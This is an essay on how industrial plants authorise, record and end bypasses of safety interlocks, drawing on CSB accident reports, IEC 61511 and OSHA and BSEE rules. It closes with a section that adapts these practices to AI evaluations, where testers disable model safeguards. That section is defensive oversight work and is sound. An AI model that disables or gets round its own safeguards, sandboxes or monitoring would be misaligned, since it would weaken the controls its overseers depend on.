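The plant's engineers had designed one backup, which mixed the vented gas with four times as much air before it reached the oxidiser. This was enough for the traces left after a normal cycle, but it would dilute an 18% concentration only to about 3.6%, which can still burn. The engineers had not foreseen that so much gas could remain at the end of a cycle.

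When a technician opened the door, the gas reached the oxidiser and caught fire, and the flame travelled back through the duct to the chamber. The explosion threw a door weighing more than 4,000 pounds about 75 feet. Flying glass cut four people in the control room, and the damage disrupted operations for nine months. The small number of injuries was largely luck, because none of the three to seven people who normally worked in the sterilisation area during a shift were there.

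The password restricted who could skip the washes, but nobody had to show that skipping them was safe. Requiring staff to measure the gas before opening the door would probably have prevented the accident, whatever they believed about the washes. Some of Sterigenics' other sterilisers had a device that could take this measurement, but this chamber did not.

### Bayer CropScience: a start-up workaround

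Bayer CropScience made the insecticide methomyl at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. The process left waste solvent that still contained methomyl. The plant burned this solvent as boiler fuel, but first had to break down the methomyl in a 4,500-gallon vessel called the residue treater.

Methomyl gives off heat as it decomposes. Operators were supposed to partly fill the vessel with clean solvent and heat it to 135°C before adding any waste. Under these conditions, the methomyl in the waste decomposed about as fast as it arrived, so it never built up. Interlocks kept the feed valve shut until the liquid was hot enough and circulating.

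The temperature interlock caused trouble because, according to more than one operator, the heater could only reach about 130°C. Some operators got used to bypassing the interlock once the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target. They then let in some waste, and the heat from its decomposition warmed the solvent the rest of the way. This had worked before because the vessel already contained plenty of hot solvent.

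The CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) describes how the same workaround failed on 28 August 2008. The unit was restarting after a long shutdown, with a new control system and a new residue treater. Staff never filled the treater with solvent or heated it. Operators bypassed the temperature interlock, as some were used to doing, and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed too. At about 4 a.m. that day, an operator began feeding waste into the nearly empty treater.

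That evening the contents were at 60–65°C. Operators had previously used the bypass when the temperature was 5 to 10 degrees too low, but now it was at least 70 degrees too low. The interlock would have kept the valve shut in both cases, but once operators had bypassed it, nothing distinguished a small shortfall from a large one.

The solvent mixture was wrong, so the methomyl stayed dissolved and no crystals appeared in the centrifuges. The operators took the lack of crystals as a sign that the unit wasn't producing methomyl, and they expected little of it in the waste so early in the start-up. Laboratory samples taken over two days had shown concentrations of up to eight times the limit, but the staff starting the unit had not reviewed the results.

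The night crew did not tell the day crew that the residue treater was in use, so nobody took the sample that the operating procedure required. When the temperature started to climb that evening, the control-room operator took it to mean that the heater was working. But the heat was coming from the methomyl, and the CSB later found the heater's steam valve closed.

By then the vessel contained at least 40% methomyl, while its pressure-relief system was designed for no more than 1%. The vessel exploded at 10:33 p.m., more than 18 hours after the feed began. The explosion killed two operators whom the control room had sent to investigate the rising pressure, one at the scene and the other 41 days later. Six firefighters and two contractors needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and officials told more than 40,000 residents to shelter indoors. Debris struck the steel shield around a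 tank of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, but did not damage the tank.

Besides the bypasses, the CSB blames broken equipment, poor training on the new control system and an inadequate safety review before the restart. But it considers the two interlocks the most important protection against a build-up of methomyl in the vessel, and either one should have kept the feed valve shut.

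Bayer could have made the workaround unnecessary by treating the weak heater as a fault. Its engineers could have installed a better heater, or studied whether a slightly lower starting temperature was safe and, if so, changed the interlock to match. Bayer also needed a rule that nobody could start the unit until someone had checked that every interlock was active. That check would have caught the programmers' bypass, which doesn't seem to have served any purpose during the restart.

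### Formosa Plastics: an emergency hose on the wrong reactor

Formosa Plastics made PVC in Illiopolis, Illinois, by reacting vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, in pressurised reactors. After each batch, an operator on the lower floor washed out the reactor and drained the water through a valve at the bottom. Opening that valve while a batch was reacting would release vinyl chloride into the building, so an interlock kept the valve shut whenever the reactor pressure exceeded 10 pounds per square inch (psi).

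However, if a reactor's pressure rose too high and other measures failed, the plant's emergency procedure required operators to open this valve under pressure and connect the reactor to an empty one through the bottom valves. Borden Chemical, which owned the plant until 2002, had therefore provided an emergency air hose that could force the valve open despite the interlock. A supervisor had to authorise its use but did not have to be present. Anyone could reach and connect the hose, and no alarm or light showed when it was connected.

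The operator who probably used the hose on 23 April 2004 died in the accident, so the CSB's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) reconstructed what happened from the positions of valves and hoses and from interviews with survivors. The operator had been cleaning reactor D306 and seems to have gone by mistake to D310, which was in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was mid-batch, at an estimated 70 psi, so the interlock kept its valve shut. The operator probably connected the hose in the belief that the valve was faulty and the reactor contained only cleaning water.

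Both reactors were clearly labelled, but the instruments that showed conditions inside them were upstairs, and operators did not normally carry radios. An operator who wondered why a valve wouldn't open had to climb the stairs to find out. After buying the plant, Formosa had also removed the group leaders, experienced workers who were usually nearby and knew when a bypass was appropriate. The one remaining supervisor on each shift was responsible for the whole plant.

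About 15,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped. Since nobody else knew about the bypass, the supervisor and the operators upstairs probably thought equipment had failed. They tried to slow the release by venting the reactor when they should have evacuated. The gas exploded within about five minutes, killing five workers and seriously injuring three.

Requiring the supervisor to be present would have given a second person the chance to notice the wrong reactor number. But such a rule can fail, as one did a year later at Formosa's plant in Delaware City. Each bottom valve there had two locks, with one key held by the cleaning operator and the other by the control-room operator. In May 2005, the control-room operator handed over the second key without leaving the control room, although the plant's policy required leaving it. The cleaning operator then went to the wrong reactor, opened both locks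 and released about 2,500 pounds of vinyl chloride. The control-room operator could have prevented the mistake only by going to look at the reactor.

After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's other three American PVC plants began requiring written permits for bypasses. The CSB concluded that such a policy, together with physical control of the hoses, would probably have prevented the accident.

### Chernobyl: protections disabled for a test

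The reactor that exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was undergoing a safety test for which staff had disabled some protections. They wanted to find out whether a turbine could power the reactor's main cooling pumps as it slowed down after a loss of electricity. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the written test plan included isolating the emergency cooling system, so it would be misleading to describe this as something the operators improvised that night. The Soviet account presented in Vienna later that year blamed flagrant violations of the safety rules by the operators, and an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) based its first report on that account, according to another article in the magazine. After new information emerged, the group revisited the causes in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident*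 (1992), known as INSAG-7, though it stood by its earlier general conclusions. The 1986 account is therefore a poor basis for judging individual bypasses. Whether a bypass broke a rule is also a separate question from whether it contributed to the accident, since even authorised bypasses can be dangerous and some unauthorised ones make no difference.

### How often bypasses figure in accidents

These cases show how a bypass can lead to an accident, but not how often this happens. The CSB's reports include some counts of similar accidents. Between 1994 and 1998, about ten explosions occurred at American plants that sterilised products with ethylene oxide or repackaged the gas, and most of these plants used oxidisers. The Formosa report lists four accidental discharges from PVC reactors between 1961 and 1980, three of which happened because someone emptied the wrong reactor. These counts suggest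 that the hazards were well known, but they don't show how many of the accidents involved a bypass.

Any count of bypasses in accident reports would probably be too low, because many bypasses leave little trace for investigators to find. At Formosa, investigators could tell from a hose that was still connected after the explosion. If the operator had disconnected it in time, or the fire had destroyed it, they might have concluded that the valve had failed.

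Even a complete count of accidents would not show how dangerous bypasses are, because that also depends on how many bypasses end without an accident. Bayer's operators had bypassed the temperature interlock in earlier start-ups with no explosion, and accident statistics leave out such cases. These three accidents are also not a random sample, since the CSB concentrates on serious ones. It investigated the Sterigenics explosion partly because people would probably have been seriously injured or even killed if they had been in the sterilisation area.

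### False beliefs about the plant

Each bypass would have been fairly harmless if the staff's beliefs had been correct. An empty chamber has no gas to wash out, waste without methomyl can't overheat, and draining a reactor full of water is routine. Reminding staff to be careful would have done little, since they had no reason to think they were taking a serious risk.

At Formosa, the interlock also warned the operator, because a valve that stayed shut was a sign of pressure in the reactor. But a stuck valve looks the same from the lower floor, and an operator who is sure of being at the right reactor will naturally suspect the valve. At Bayer, operators could already blame a weak heater when the temperature interlock blocked the feed. An interlock that often blocks work for a familiar reason becomes a poor warning when the reason is new.

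Better information was available at both plants. Bayer's laboratory had already measured the methomyl, and a gauge upstairs at Formosa showed the pressure in D310. The most useful rule would have required staff to check such a measurement before each bypass, because the result would not have depended on what they already believed.

### Approval without a review of the hazard

Under safety guidance from the CDC, the US public health agency, workers at ethylene oxide sterilisation plants should get management approval before changing the process or its safety interlocks. The technicians at Sterigenics got their supervisor's approval, but it didn't help because the supervisor shared their misunderstanding. Senior managers had assumed the supervisor knew enough to make such decisions alone. The guidance also recommends measuring the gas before opening the vent, which would have helped far more.

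At Bayer, operators could bypass an interlock without asking anyone. The new control system protected its safety interlocks with a password that operators didn't have, but supervisors often left themselves logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome interlocks during start-up. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer also replaced the unit's first-line supervisors with self-directed teams. By 2008, its managers were so far removed from daily operations that they didn't know some operators were bypassing critical interlocks.

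Formosa required approval for bypasses, but an operator could easily ignore the rule. A 1992 hazard review had recommended that a supervisor witness every bypass in person and that Borden replace the air hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key. Borden did neither. In 1999, another review team recognised that someone might empty a running reactor by mistake, with potentially severe results, but accepted the interlock, written procedures and training as adequate protection.

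A stricter approval rule could delay operators in an emergency, when they may need to open the valve within minutes and the supervisor may be at the other end of the plant. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the hose close to the reactors, but a weak one for leaving it unlocked, especially if a supervisor has to give permission anyway.

### Routine use

When operators bypass an interlock routinely, the plant's safety calculations can be badly wrong. In 2005, Bayer's reviewers considered whether the residue treater might burst and decided it needed no further protection, partly because they assumed the temperature interlock would be active. They apparently didn't know about the weak heater or the workaround.

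Suppose, using invented figures, that an interlock fails once in every hundred times it is needed when active, but operators bypass it during half of all start-ups. If the dangerous situation arises only at start-up, and is equally likely with and without the bypass, the interlock's overall probability of failure on demand is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 51%. A reviewer who didn't know about the bypass would use 1%. Making the interlock more reliable would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the bypass.

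There is evidence of only one earlier unauthorised use of the hose at Formosa, but other safety equipment there was just as easy to disable. Wooden blocks for holding back the fire-protection water sprays hung beside the valves. A toggle switch turned off the gas detectors, and only its position showed that they were off. Staff needed these bypasses for maintenance, but could easily have forgotten to remove a block or turn the detectors back on. The CSB argues that a rigorous analysis would probably not have counted the reactor interlock as a separate layer of protection, because its bypass was so easy to use and so hard to detect.

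The technicians in the Sterigenics accident asked for permission to skip the washes and had a specific reason for skipping them that day, so routine use of the bypass does not seem to explain the accident. A company that looks only for bad habits could miss this kind of bypass, which can cause an explosion the first time someone tries it.

### Warnings before the accidents

All three plants had earlier warnings. In 1993, when Bayer's methomyl unit belonged to another company, an explosion there killed a worker. The investigators recommended revising the unit's procedures for bypassing interlocks, including temporary bypasses during start-up. Fifteen years later, operators were still making such bypasses informally.

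Sterigenics' Ontario plant had a warning from a plant in nearby Vernon, where an operator opened the wrong steriliser in 1997 and caused an explosion. The company that then owned both plants recommended better interlocks and gas monitoring at all its sites. But officials decided the same accident could not happen at Ontario, because nobody could open its automated sterilisers mid-cycle.

Managers at Formosa's Illiopolis plant made a similar judgement about a June 2003 accident at the company's plant in Baton Rouge, Louisiana. An operator went to the wrong reactor and released about 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride, which dispersed without catching fire. The Illiopolis managers took no action because their bottom valves had an interlock, unlike those at Baton Rouge.

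The differences were real, but in both cases the supposed advantage was a safeguard that staff could bypass. An automated cycle prevents staff from opening a steriliser too early only if nobody can make the computer skip ahead. Managers who dismiss another plant's accident because their own has an extra safeguard should check how easily someone could turn that safeguard off.

Formosa's Illiopolis plant had a clear warning in February 2004, though hindsight probably makes some of the other warnings look clearer than they were. An operator used the emergency air hose without permission and emptied a running reactor into another tank, releasing vinyl chloride into the air. Formosa retrained its operators and set a deadline of 1 April to redesign the bypass. Staff met several times but couldn't agree on a design, and the hoses were still in place at the time of the explosion, 22 days after the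 deadline.

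## How process plants authorise, record and end a bypass

After the Illiopolis explosion, Formosa's other PVC plants adopted a written permit system for bypassing safety devices. Under such a system, one person typically requests a bypass and gives a reason, and another approves it for a limited time, provided that other protection is in place. Staff keep a record of the bypass until the device is working again. Procedures from TOTAL's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, and from the oil company Chevron show how this works and where it can go wrong.

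### What the rules require

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety instrumented functions. The International Electrotechnical Commission's current series (IEC, 2026) still contains the 2016 edition of the standard's main part, with a 2017 amendment.

*The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) quotes two important clauses on bypasses that the edition added. A company must define the longest time that a safety system may stay in bypass for repair or testing while the plant keeps running. It must also provide compensating measures for as long as the bypass lasts. Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, quotes several other clauses. Under these, a plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Every bypass needs authorisation, a visible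 indication and a log entry, and it should leave the alarms and the manual shutdown working.

Goteti (2020), in *Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511*, wrote that no country made the standard compulsory but that engineers considered it good practice. That reputation gives it some indirect legal force in the United States. Under the process safety rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), 29 CFR 1910.119, sites that hold large enough quantities of listed hazardous chemicals must document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices".

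OSHA (2000) accepted an earlier American standard for safety systems as one such practice, though not the only one. It later accepted the 2004 American version of IEC 61511, according to *OSHA endorses ISA 84 standards for use in process*. An employer can therefore choose which standard to follow. According to *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (Galassi, 2016), OSHA presumes a violation if an employer departs from a "shall" in the standard the employer has adopted, though the employer can try to justify the departure. OSHA makes no such presumption about a "should".

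The clauses on time limits, compensating measures and the log all use "shall". But Galassi explains that employers don't have to bring their equipment or practices up to a newer edition unless it is explicitly retroactive. An American plant that adopted the 2004 version may therefore have no duty to follow the bypass clauses added in 2016.

OSHA uses these standards when it penalises companies. After the explosion at Illiopolis, it cited Formosa for failing to document that some of its older control systems met good engineering practice. The citation, quoted in Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs*, named the American standard as an example of such practice.

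OSHA's rule also requires management of change, which means written procedures for any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except replacing a part with an equivalent one, according to the August 2026 text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Before the change, staff must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, the time period it needs and who has to authorise it. The employer must inform and train the affected workers before they start up that part of the process.

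This part of the rule doesn't mention bypasses or set a maximum time, so companies have to decide when a bypass counts as a change. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long served on the American standards committee, regards every bypass as a temporary change and recommends handling it in management-of-change software, which Kenexis sells. TOTAL and Chevron start with a simpler permit and use management of change only for longer bypasses.

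The companies' approach is practical, because a full review of every short sensor test would take a lot of time and could easily become a formality. But the length of a bypass is a poor guide to its danger. At Illiopolis, the gas exploded within minutes, so a fuller review that began on the third day would not have helped. Requiring the fuller review from the start would probably be better whenever the bypassed device is the main protection against a fatal accident.

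The American offshore rule 30 CFR 250.869, *General platform operations* (eCFR, August 2026 text), allows oil and gas platforms to take a safety device out of service temporarily, and only for start-up, maintenance or testing. They may take out only the minimum number of devices. Staff must flag each one and monitor the missing function until the device is back in service. On a platform with a computerised safety system, the people monitoring must be able to see the relevant operating conditions, override the bypass and stop production. They must also be in instant contact with the staff doing the work.

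The offshore rule is stricter for some systems. An operator needs the regulator's approval before bypassing any part of a platform's emergency shutdown, fire detection or gas detection for a start-up. If the operator bypasses part of the emergency shutdown system for maintenance, it must take precautions that give equivalent protection. Like OSHA's rule, the offshore rule doesn't limit how many hours a bypass can last.

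### Checking that the fault is real

Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes TOTAL's procedure, which distinguishes three types of bypass. Staff use a maintenance bypass to test or repair a safety system, and an operational bypass to keep the plant running after they have confirmed that an instrument has failed. They use a permissive bypass during start-up, when a safety system has already tripped and would otherwise stop the process from reaching normal conditions.

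Before an operational bypass, the operator must confirm from other signals or symptoms that the instrument is faulty and that the safety system isn't responding to a real danger. A history of poor reliability isn't enough to assume a fault. This check was missing at Formosa, where the operator probably mistook a working interlock for a stuck valve.

TOTAL has separate rules for process upsets. Staff may use a bypass if they know the cause and have a well-practised way of correcting it, provided that a recognised procedure covers it and the right person approves. They may never use one when the cause is unknown. This ban makes sense because nobody can choose suitable compensating measures for an unknown problem. It is less useful when staff are confident but wrong about the cause, as they were in the chemical plant accidents.

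Chevron's *Bypassing Critical Protections* (2018) prohibits bypasses to maintain production during an upset, whether or not staff know the cause of the upset. This closes the gap in TOTAL's rule but creates another, because a supervisor who wants to keep production going can usually describe the bypass as maintenance. A plant could sensibly adopt both bans. Chevron also requires staff to consider alternatives before bypassing anything, and forbids them to use a bypass to delay a device's scheduled inspection.

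### Assessing the hazard and replacing the protection

Deshpande's example is a petrol tank like the one described earlier. About once in ten years, someone sends petrol to the wrong tank. If the tank overflows, the petrol could catch fire and kill a worker. Two protections can prevent an overflow: a high-level alarm, after which an operator should stop the flow, and the automatic shut-off. If staff bypass the shut-off, preventing an overflow depends on the alarm and the operator alone.

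To assess a bypass, an operator needs to know what the safety function prevents and which other protections remain. At many plants, this information is only in long hazard-analysis reports. TOTAL put it in a database for operators. For each safety function, the database describes the possible accident and its severity, the other protections, the instruments involved, the required reliability and testing, and the measures to take during a bypass. Operators can then check that the remaining protections are working and see which trips are for safety and which only control the process, a distinction that had been unclear.

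The suggested measures for the tank include confirming that the petrol is going to the right one, checking that it has room for the whole delivery, comparing the rise in level with the flow, and watching the level throughout. If a level instrument shows a fault, the operator has to stop filling and investigate.

TOTAL collected its measures from experienced operators and had their supervisors validate them. This captures a lot of practical knowledge, but at Sterigenics the supervisor and the technicians shared a mistaken belief. The database is a stronger check because it takes its account of each hazard from the formal hazard studies.

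When a person takes over from a bypassed device, Marszal recommends written instructions specifying which measurement to watch, the value at which to act and what to do. The plant also has to establish that a person could realistically act in time. An operator can reasonably watch a large tank fill over several hours, but a fast chemical reaction may leave no time to read a gauge and walk to a valve.

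Chevron requires a qualified person to monitor continually if no equivalent device can detect the same condition and respond to it. *Requirements for IEC 61511 best practice compliance* (Grone, 2019) points out that IEC 61511 also requires plants to track failures in equipment used for compensating measures. Without these records, a plant could keep relying on a hand-operated valve that often sticks.

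### TOTAL's bypass form

Staff at Port Arthur record the request, the approval and any extensions on one electronic form.

| Part of the form | What staff enter |
|---|---|
| Identification | Bypass number and status; tag number and details of the instrument |
| Type | Safety or ordinary process bypass; maintenance or operation; procedural or instrument failure |
| Reason | Reason for the bypass; work order number |
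| Effects | Equipment affected; whether the bypass leaves it without relief protection; whether this is a critical safety or environmental measure |
| Equipment owner | Signature, date and time |
| Installation | Tag number of the bypassed device; whether the bypass is in the control system, in a logic controller or a physical jumper wire; method; installer's name, date and time |
| Jumper wire, if used | Its tag number and connection point; terminal strip and terminal number; cabinet and its location |
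| Risk controls | Three numbered lines for compensating measures |
| Supervisor | Name, signature, date and time; a box to tick if an operator signs on the supervisor's behalf |
| Renewals | Five lines, each with a date, a time and approvals from the equipment owner, the control operator and a supervisor; a further line for a review |
| Extended use | Extra hours and justification; name, signature, date and time |
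| Long-term strategy | Details of the plan; management-of-change and work notification numbers |

By signing, the supervisor confirms that the compensating measures are in place and will remain effective for up to 60 hours. This is more useful than a signature that only permits the bypass, because it gives the supervisor a reason to check the measures. The question about relief protection is also useful, since a relief valve may be the last thing preventing a vessel from bursting. The exact position of a jumper wire matters because someone on a later shift has to find and remove it.

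An operator may sign on the supervisor's behalf if the supervisor knows about the bypass and the controls it needs. That helps when the supervisor is at the other end of the refinery, but it can mean that the independent check is only a phone call. The form also has no separate box for how staff confirmed the fault, or for who removed the bypass and tested the device, though both would be easy to add.

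TOTAL doesn't require staff to complete the risk assessment form for a permissive bypass. It reasons that the safety system has already tripped and the start-up procedure already requires close monitoring. Luis Garcia, who worked for Siemens, criticises this kind of practice in Control Engineering's *When should you bypass your safety system?*. He argues that start-ups are among the most dangerous periods at a plant, and that a bypass makes operators stand in for the safety system when they are busiest. Garcia's point seems right, and TOTAL's exemption is probably the weakest part of its procedure.

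### Installation, display and shift handover

Plants need to prevent unauthorised staff from installing a bypass. IEC 61511 suggests key locks and passwords, and Chevron requires staff to secure bypass keys, codes and cards when not in use. These controls fail if supervisors leave the system open for everyone else, as Bayer's shared logins showed.

A properly designed bypass stops a sensor from triggering a shutdown but leaves its reading and alarms available to the operator. An engineer can also prevent the shutdown by *forcing* a value, which means using the programming computer to fix an input or output regardless of what the equipment is doing. If a tank's level reading is forced to 50%, the operator will see a half-full tank even while it overflows. Marszal reads the standard as allowing forcing only for maintenance, with a written procedure and controlled access. The standard also requires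 an announcement or alarm when anyone forces a value without taking the safety system out of service.

Chevron keeps a register of current bypasses in the main control centre, where anyone in the room can read it, and marks each bypass with a physical tag or an electronic flag. TOTAL posts the completed form at the unit's control console. Deshpande lists paper forms as a common problem with bypass procedures, because the control operator, the supervisor and the operator outside could each have a copy showing a different status. An electronic form should prevent this if staff update it when they change the equipment.

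At each change of shift, TOTAL's staff must record any bypass in the supervisor's report and the handover books, and tell the next shift about it in person. Doing both is sensible because operators can forget to mention a bypass or miss a written entry.

### Expiry and renewal

TOTAL allows each bypass to last up to 60 hours, or five shifts. The five renewal lines on the form suggest that each shift is meant to approve the bypass again. After 60 hours, staff need authorisation for "extended use", based on a risk assessment. When the extension runs out, they must implement a "long-term strategy", an approved plan of temporary measures or plant changes that gives equivalent protection and removes the need for the bypass. This plan can go through management of change.

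These stages are useful because at each one someone has to decide whether the bypass should continue. But the form doesn't limit the number of extra hours, and a shift supervisor can authorise both the original bypass and the extension. A stricter procedure would require a more senior person to approve the extension, preferably someone who isn't responsible for that shift's production.

At Chevron, a bypass that lasts more than 72 hours goes to management of change. Chevron's standard doesn't explain this figure, but it is common in safety calculations. According to Marszal, it comes from the working week. If an instrument fails at 5:30 on a Friday evening, a 72-hour limit lets the plant wait for Monday's day shift to repair it. The repair itself should take only a few hours.

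Marszal advises setting the limit from the plant's own reliability calculations, which already assume a maximum time for each repair and test. If the engineers assumed 24 hours, a general company limit of 72 would allow three times the exposure they planned for. Derbyshire adds that the assumed repair times are often too optimistic because the plant has to wait for parts. The 2016 edition therefore requires plants to keep suitable spares, which may shorten bypasses more than requiring another signature would.

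Chevron exempts a sensor test from its standard if the bypass lasts no more than 30 minutes, no other bypass is active in the same area, field and control-room staff are in constant contact, and the plant has a written, risk-based test procedure for the device. It also exempts test and start-up bypasses that end automatically after a set time.

A bypass that ends automatically is safer than one that someone must remember to end. Garcia describes a gas dryer whose operators bypassed all its temperature sensors at start-up and were supposed to restore them one at a time within ten minutes. In the proposed automatic version, the operator presses a button and the safety system allows a low temperature for ten minutes. If the dryer still isn't warm enough by then, the system shuts it down. An automatic end would be much harder to arrange for a repair, because a bypass that ended before the repair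 was finished could shut down the plant unnecessarily.

### What 60 hours does to the failure probability

Suppose a safety function has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, so it fails on average once in every 200 times it is needed. Engineers sort safety functions by this probability into bands called safety integrity levels, or SILs. This one is in SIL 2, which covers probabilities from 0.001 to 0.01.

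If staff bypass the function for 60 hours in a year, it is out of action for 60 ÷ 8,760 = 0.00685 of the time. During those hours, its probability of failure is 1. The average for the year is therefore

0.00685 × 1 + 0.99315 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0118

This is more than twice the original figure and too high for SIL 2. To keep the average at 0.01, the plant would have to limit the bypass to about 44 hours a year.

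A manager who looked only at the annual average could also easily miss how unevenly the risk is distributed. During the bypass, an accident is 200 times as likely as usual. If dangerous events are equally likely at any time, about 58% of the year's risk from this hazard falls within those 60 hours, which are less than 1% of the year.

Goteti calculates how bypassing a safety function for eight hours affects the average risk over a single day. The calculation assumes that a dangerous event occurs once in ten years, a relief valve fails to stop it once in a hundred times, and the safety function has a failure probability of 0.00494. The company's target is no more than one fatal accident in 100,000 years. With the bypass, the risk averaged over that day is equivalent to one fatal accident in about 3,000 years, or 34 times the target.

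TOTAL's 60-hour limit applies to each bypass, not to the hours accumulated over a year. Two 60-hour bypasses in a year would raise the average to about 0.019. If the instrument fails once in ten years and each repair takes 60 hours, the long-run average rises only to about 0.0057. The limit is therefore reasonable for a reliable instrument but far too generous for one that keeps failing. A plant has to add up each device's bypass hours to know which kind it has.

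These figures also hold only if a dangerous event is no more likely during the bypass than at other times, which is probably untrue of a start-up bypass. If such events were ten times as likely during the 60 hours, the function would fail to stop about 7% of the year's dangerous events, which is well outside SIL 2.

Engineers may also be wrong about how often dangerous events occur. Grone describes a refinery heater whose designers expected its low-gas shutdown to be needed about once in 30 years. Budget cuts later reduced filter changes from four a year to one, the filters clogged, and the shutdown was triggered five times in five years. Each hour of bypassing the shutdown was therefore about 30 times as risky as the designers had expected.

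### How much compensating measures help

If another person or device takes over during the bypass, the probability of failure in those hours is lower than 1. Goteti gives typical failure probabilities for people. An operator responding to an alarm fails about one time in ten. A trained operator who isn't under stress may fail as rarely as one time in a hundred, while an operator under stress fails at least half the time. The table applies these values to the same safety function, whose normal failure probability is 0.005.

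| Replacement during the bypass | Its failure probability | Risk during the bypass, compared with normal | Yearly average with 60 hours of bypass | Hours a year before the average reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 times | 0.0118 | 44 |
| Operator under stress, at best | 0.5 | 100 times | 0.0084 | 88 |
| Operator responding to an alarm | 0.1 | 20 times | 0.0057 | 461 |
| Trained operator without stress, at best | 0.01 | 2 times | 0.0050 | 8,760 (all year) |

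A good compensating measure reduces risk far more than a slightly shorter time limit. If the measure is an operator who fails one time in ten, the plant could keep the bypass in place for 60 hours and stay comfortably within SIL 2. Even then, the risk during the bypass would be 20 times the normal level. Chevron requires the person monitoring to be able to provide "the same level of protection" as the device, which few people could do for a SIL 2 function.

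The calculation works only if the compensating measure is independent of the protections already counted. In Deshpande's tank example, the original risk assessment included an operator who responds to the high-level alarm. If the compensating measure is for the same operator to watch the same gauge, the plant has counted one protection twice, because a stuck gauge would defeat both the alarm response and the watch. A second person who measures the level by other means would add protection.

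Some measures make the dangerous event less likely instead of replacing the safety function. If checking the pipework before each delivery prevented nine out of ten misdirected deliveries, it would cut the risk during the bypass from 200 times the normal level to 20 times. Staff could also postpone deliveries to that tank until the repair is finished, which would remove nearly all the risk of overfilling. Production managers may not like this option, but a hazard assessment should at least include it.

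### Removing the bypass

A repaired device may still not work if, for example, a technician connected a new sensor incorrectly or left a valve closed between the sensor and the pipe. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 therefore requires a proof test, which is designed to reveal hidden faults, after a repair. If engineers have changed the safety system's program, they must also validate the whole system again.

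Chevron requires each site to have a process for confirming that a protection is back in service, and to tell the affected staff. TOTAL requires staff to remove a start-up bypass as soon as conditions are stable enough for the safety system to reset. In the software workflow that Marszal recommends, a bypass stays on the list of active bypasses until someone closes it, and the system emails staff when it is overdue. If someone closes the record while the jumper wire is still in place, the list will omit an active bypass, which is more dangerous than listing one that has been removed. Only a test of the device itself would catch that error.

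### How well plants follow their procedures

Good evidence on compliance is hard to find. Deshpande reports that TOTAL's changes improved the handling of bypasses across shifts but gives no before-and-after figures. Several of the other engineers quoted here work for companies that sell safety systems or software.

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE, 2025), which regulates American offshore platforms, inspected five production platforms, each run by a different company. Many of the operators had policies for tagging and tracking bypasses, but staff were not adequately recording the bypasses, either on paper or electronically. At several facilities, the software that stores past operating data was not working, so nobody could easily reconstruct what had happened.

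Staff also bypassed more than they needed to. They often used a "maintenance bypass" for every purpose because it was convenient and prevented unnecessary shutdowns. On a pressure sensor that protects against both high and low pressure, a maintenance bypass turned off both protections, although a start-up may require turning off only the low-pressure one. Some platforms had a single control that bypassed a whole group of devices. In most cases, keeping bypasses to a minimum depended solely on the competence of the control-room operator, who had no list of the bypasses needed for common tasks.

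The companies disagreed about what the offshore rule allows. Several permitted bypasses for "repair" and "troubleshooting", which the rule doesn't mention, and their procedures defined "maintenance" poorly. Repair seems to be part of maintenance, but troubleshooting is harder to justify. Staff who are still looking for the cause of a problem may not yet know whether the device is faulty, which TOTAL would require them to confirm first.

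Time limits were also weak in places. Some operators left devices, including emergency shutdown controls at boat landings, in bypass for long periods because waves or weather kept setting them off. One company allowed certain bypasses to last 12 hours after only a conversation between the control-room operator and the platform's manager. Several companies' procedures required audits of how well staff followed them, but BSEE received no such audits for these platforms.

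In the most serious case, a project team changed the safety system's program so that it could bypass groups of devices during construction, while the platform was shut down. Nobody reversed the changes before production resumed, and the platform produced oil or gas without the staff knowing that its entire safety system was in bypass.

Five platforms are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and BSEE chose them through a risk-based programme, so they may be worse than average. But all five companies were under a binding rule specifically about bypasses, and many also had their own written procedures. BSEE now recommends that operators log the reason for every bypass and its start and end times, show every bypassed device on the control screens, and confirm before a project ends that the project team has reversed any temporary changes to the program.

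## A bypass procedure for AI evaluations

BSEE wants offshore operators to log why each bypass began and when it ended. Evaluators could keep a similar record when they switch off an AI model's safeguards. Since July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have worked mainly on measures to compensate for disabled safeguards, such as stronger sandboxes, tighter network limits and live monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic have published less about who should approve removing a safeguard, when it should be restored and how to confirm that it has been.

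Industrial plants have rules for bypassing safeguards, and many of them also apply to AI evaluations. In the procedure below, the steps credited to an AI developer or a government body are published practice. The other steps and the example permit, which is for a fictional developer, are suggestions adapted from plant rules.

### Asking to remove a safeguard

At a refinery, a safety device stays on until someone asks to bypass it. AI research teams often start from a bare set-up instead. To adopt a permit system, a developer would have to start each evaluation with every safeguard on and have the test team request each removal separately. Under such a system, OpenAI's team would have needed a reason to leave out the review of risky tool calls in July.

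AISI has made this change for internet access, which its staff must now justify each time. It is also building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, so that a tester who needs one website doesn't have to allow access to all of them.

OpenAI has gone further for its riskiest jobs, which it now bars from reaching the internet directly or through another system. They can use only a service that supplies cached web pages. Other research jobs may fetch live pages through that service, but only case by case. In October, Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the company had also switched to a stored copy of the web for training its most advanced models.

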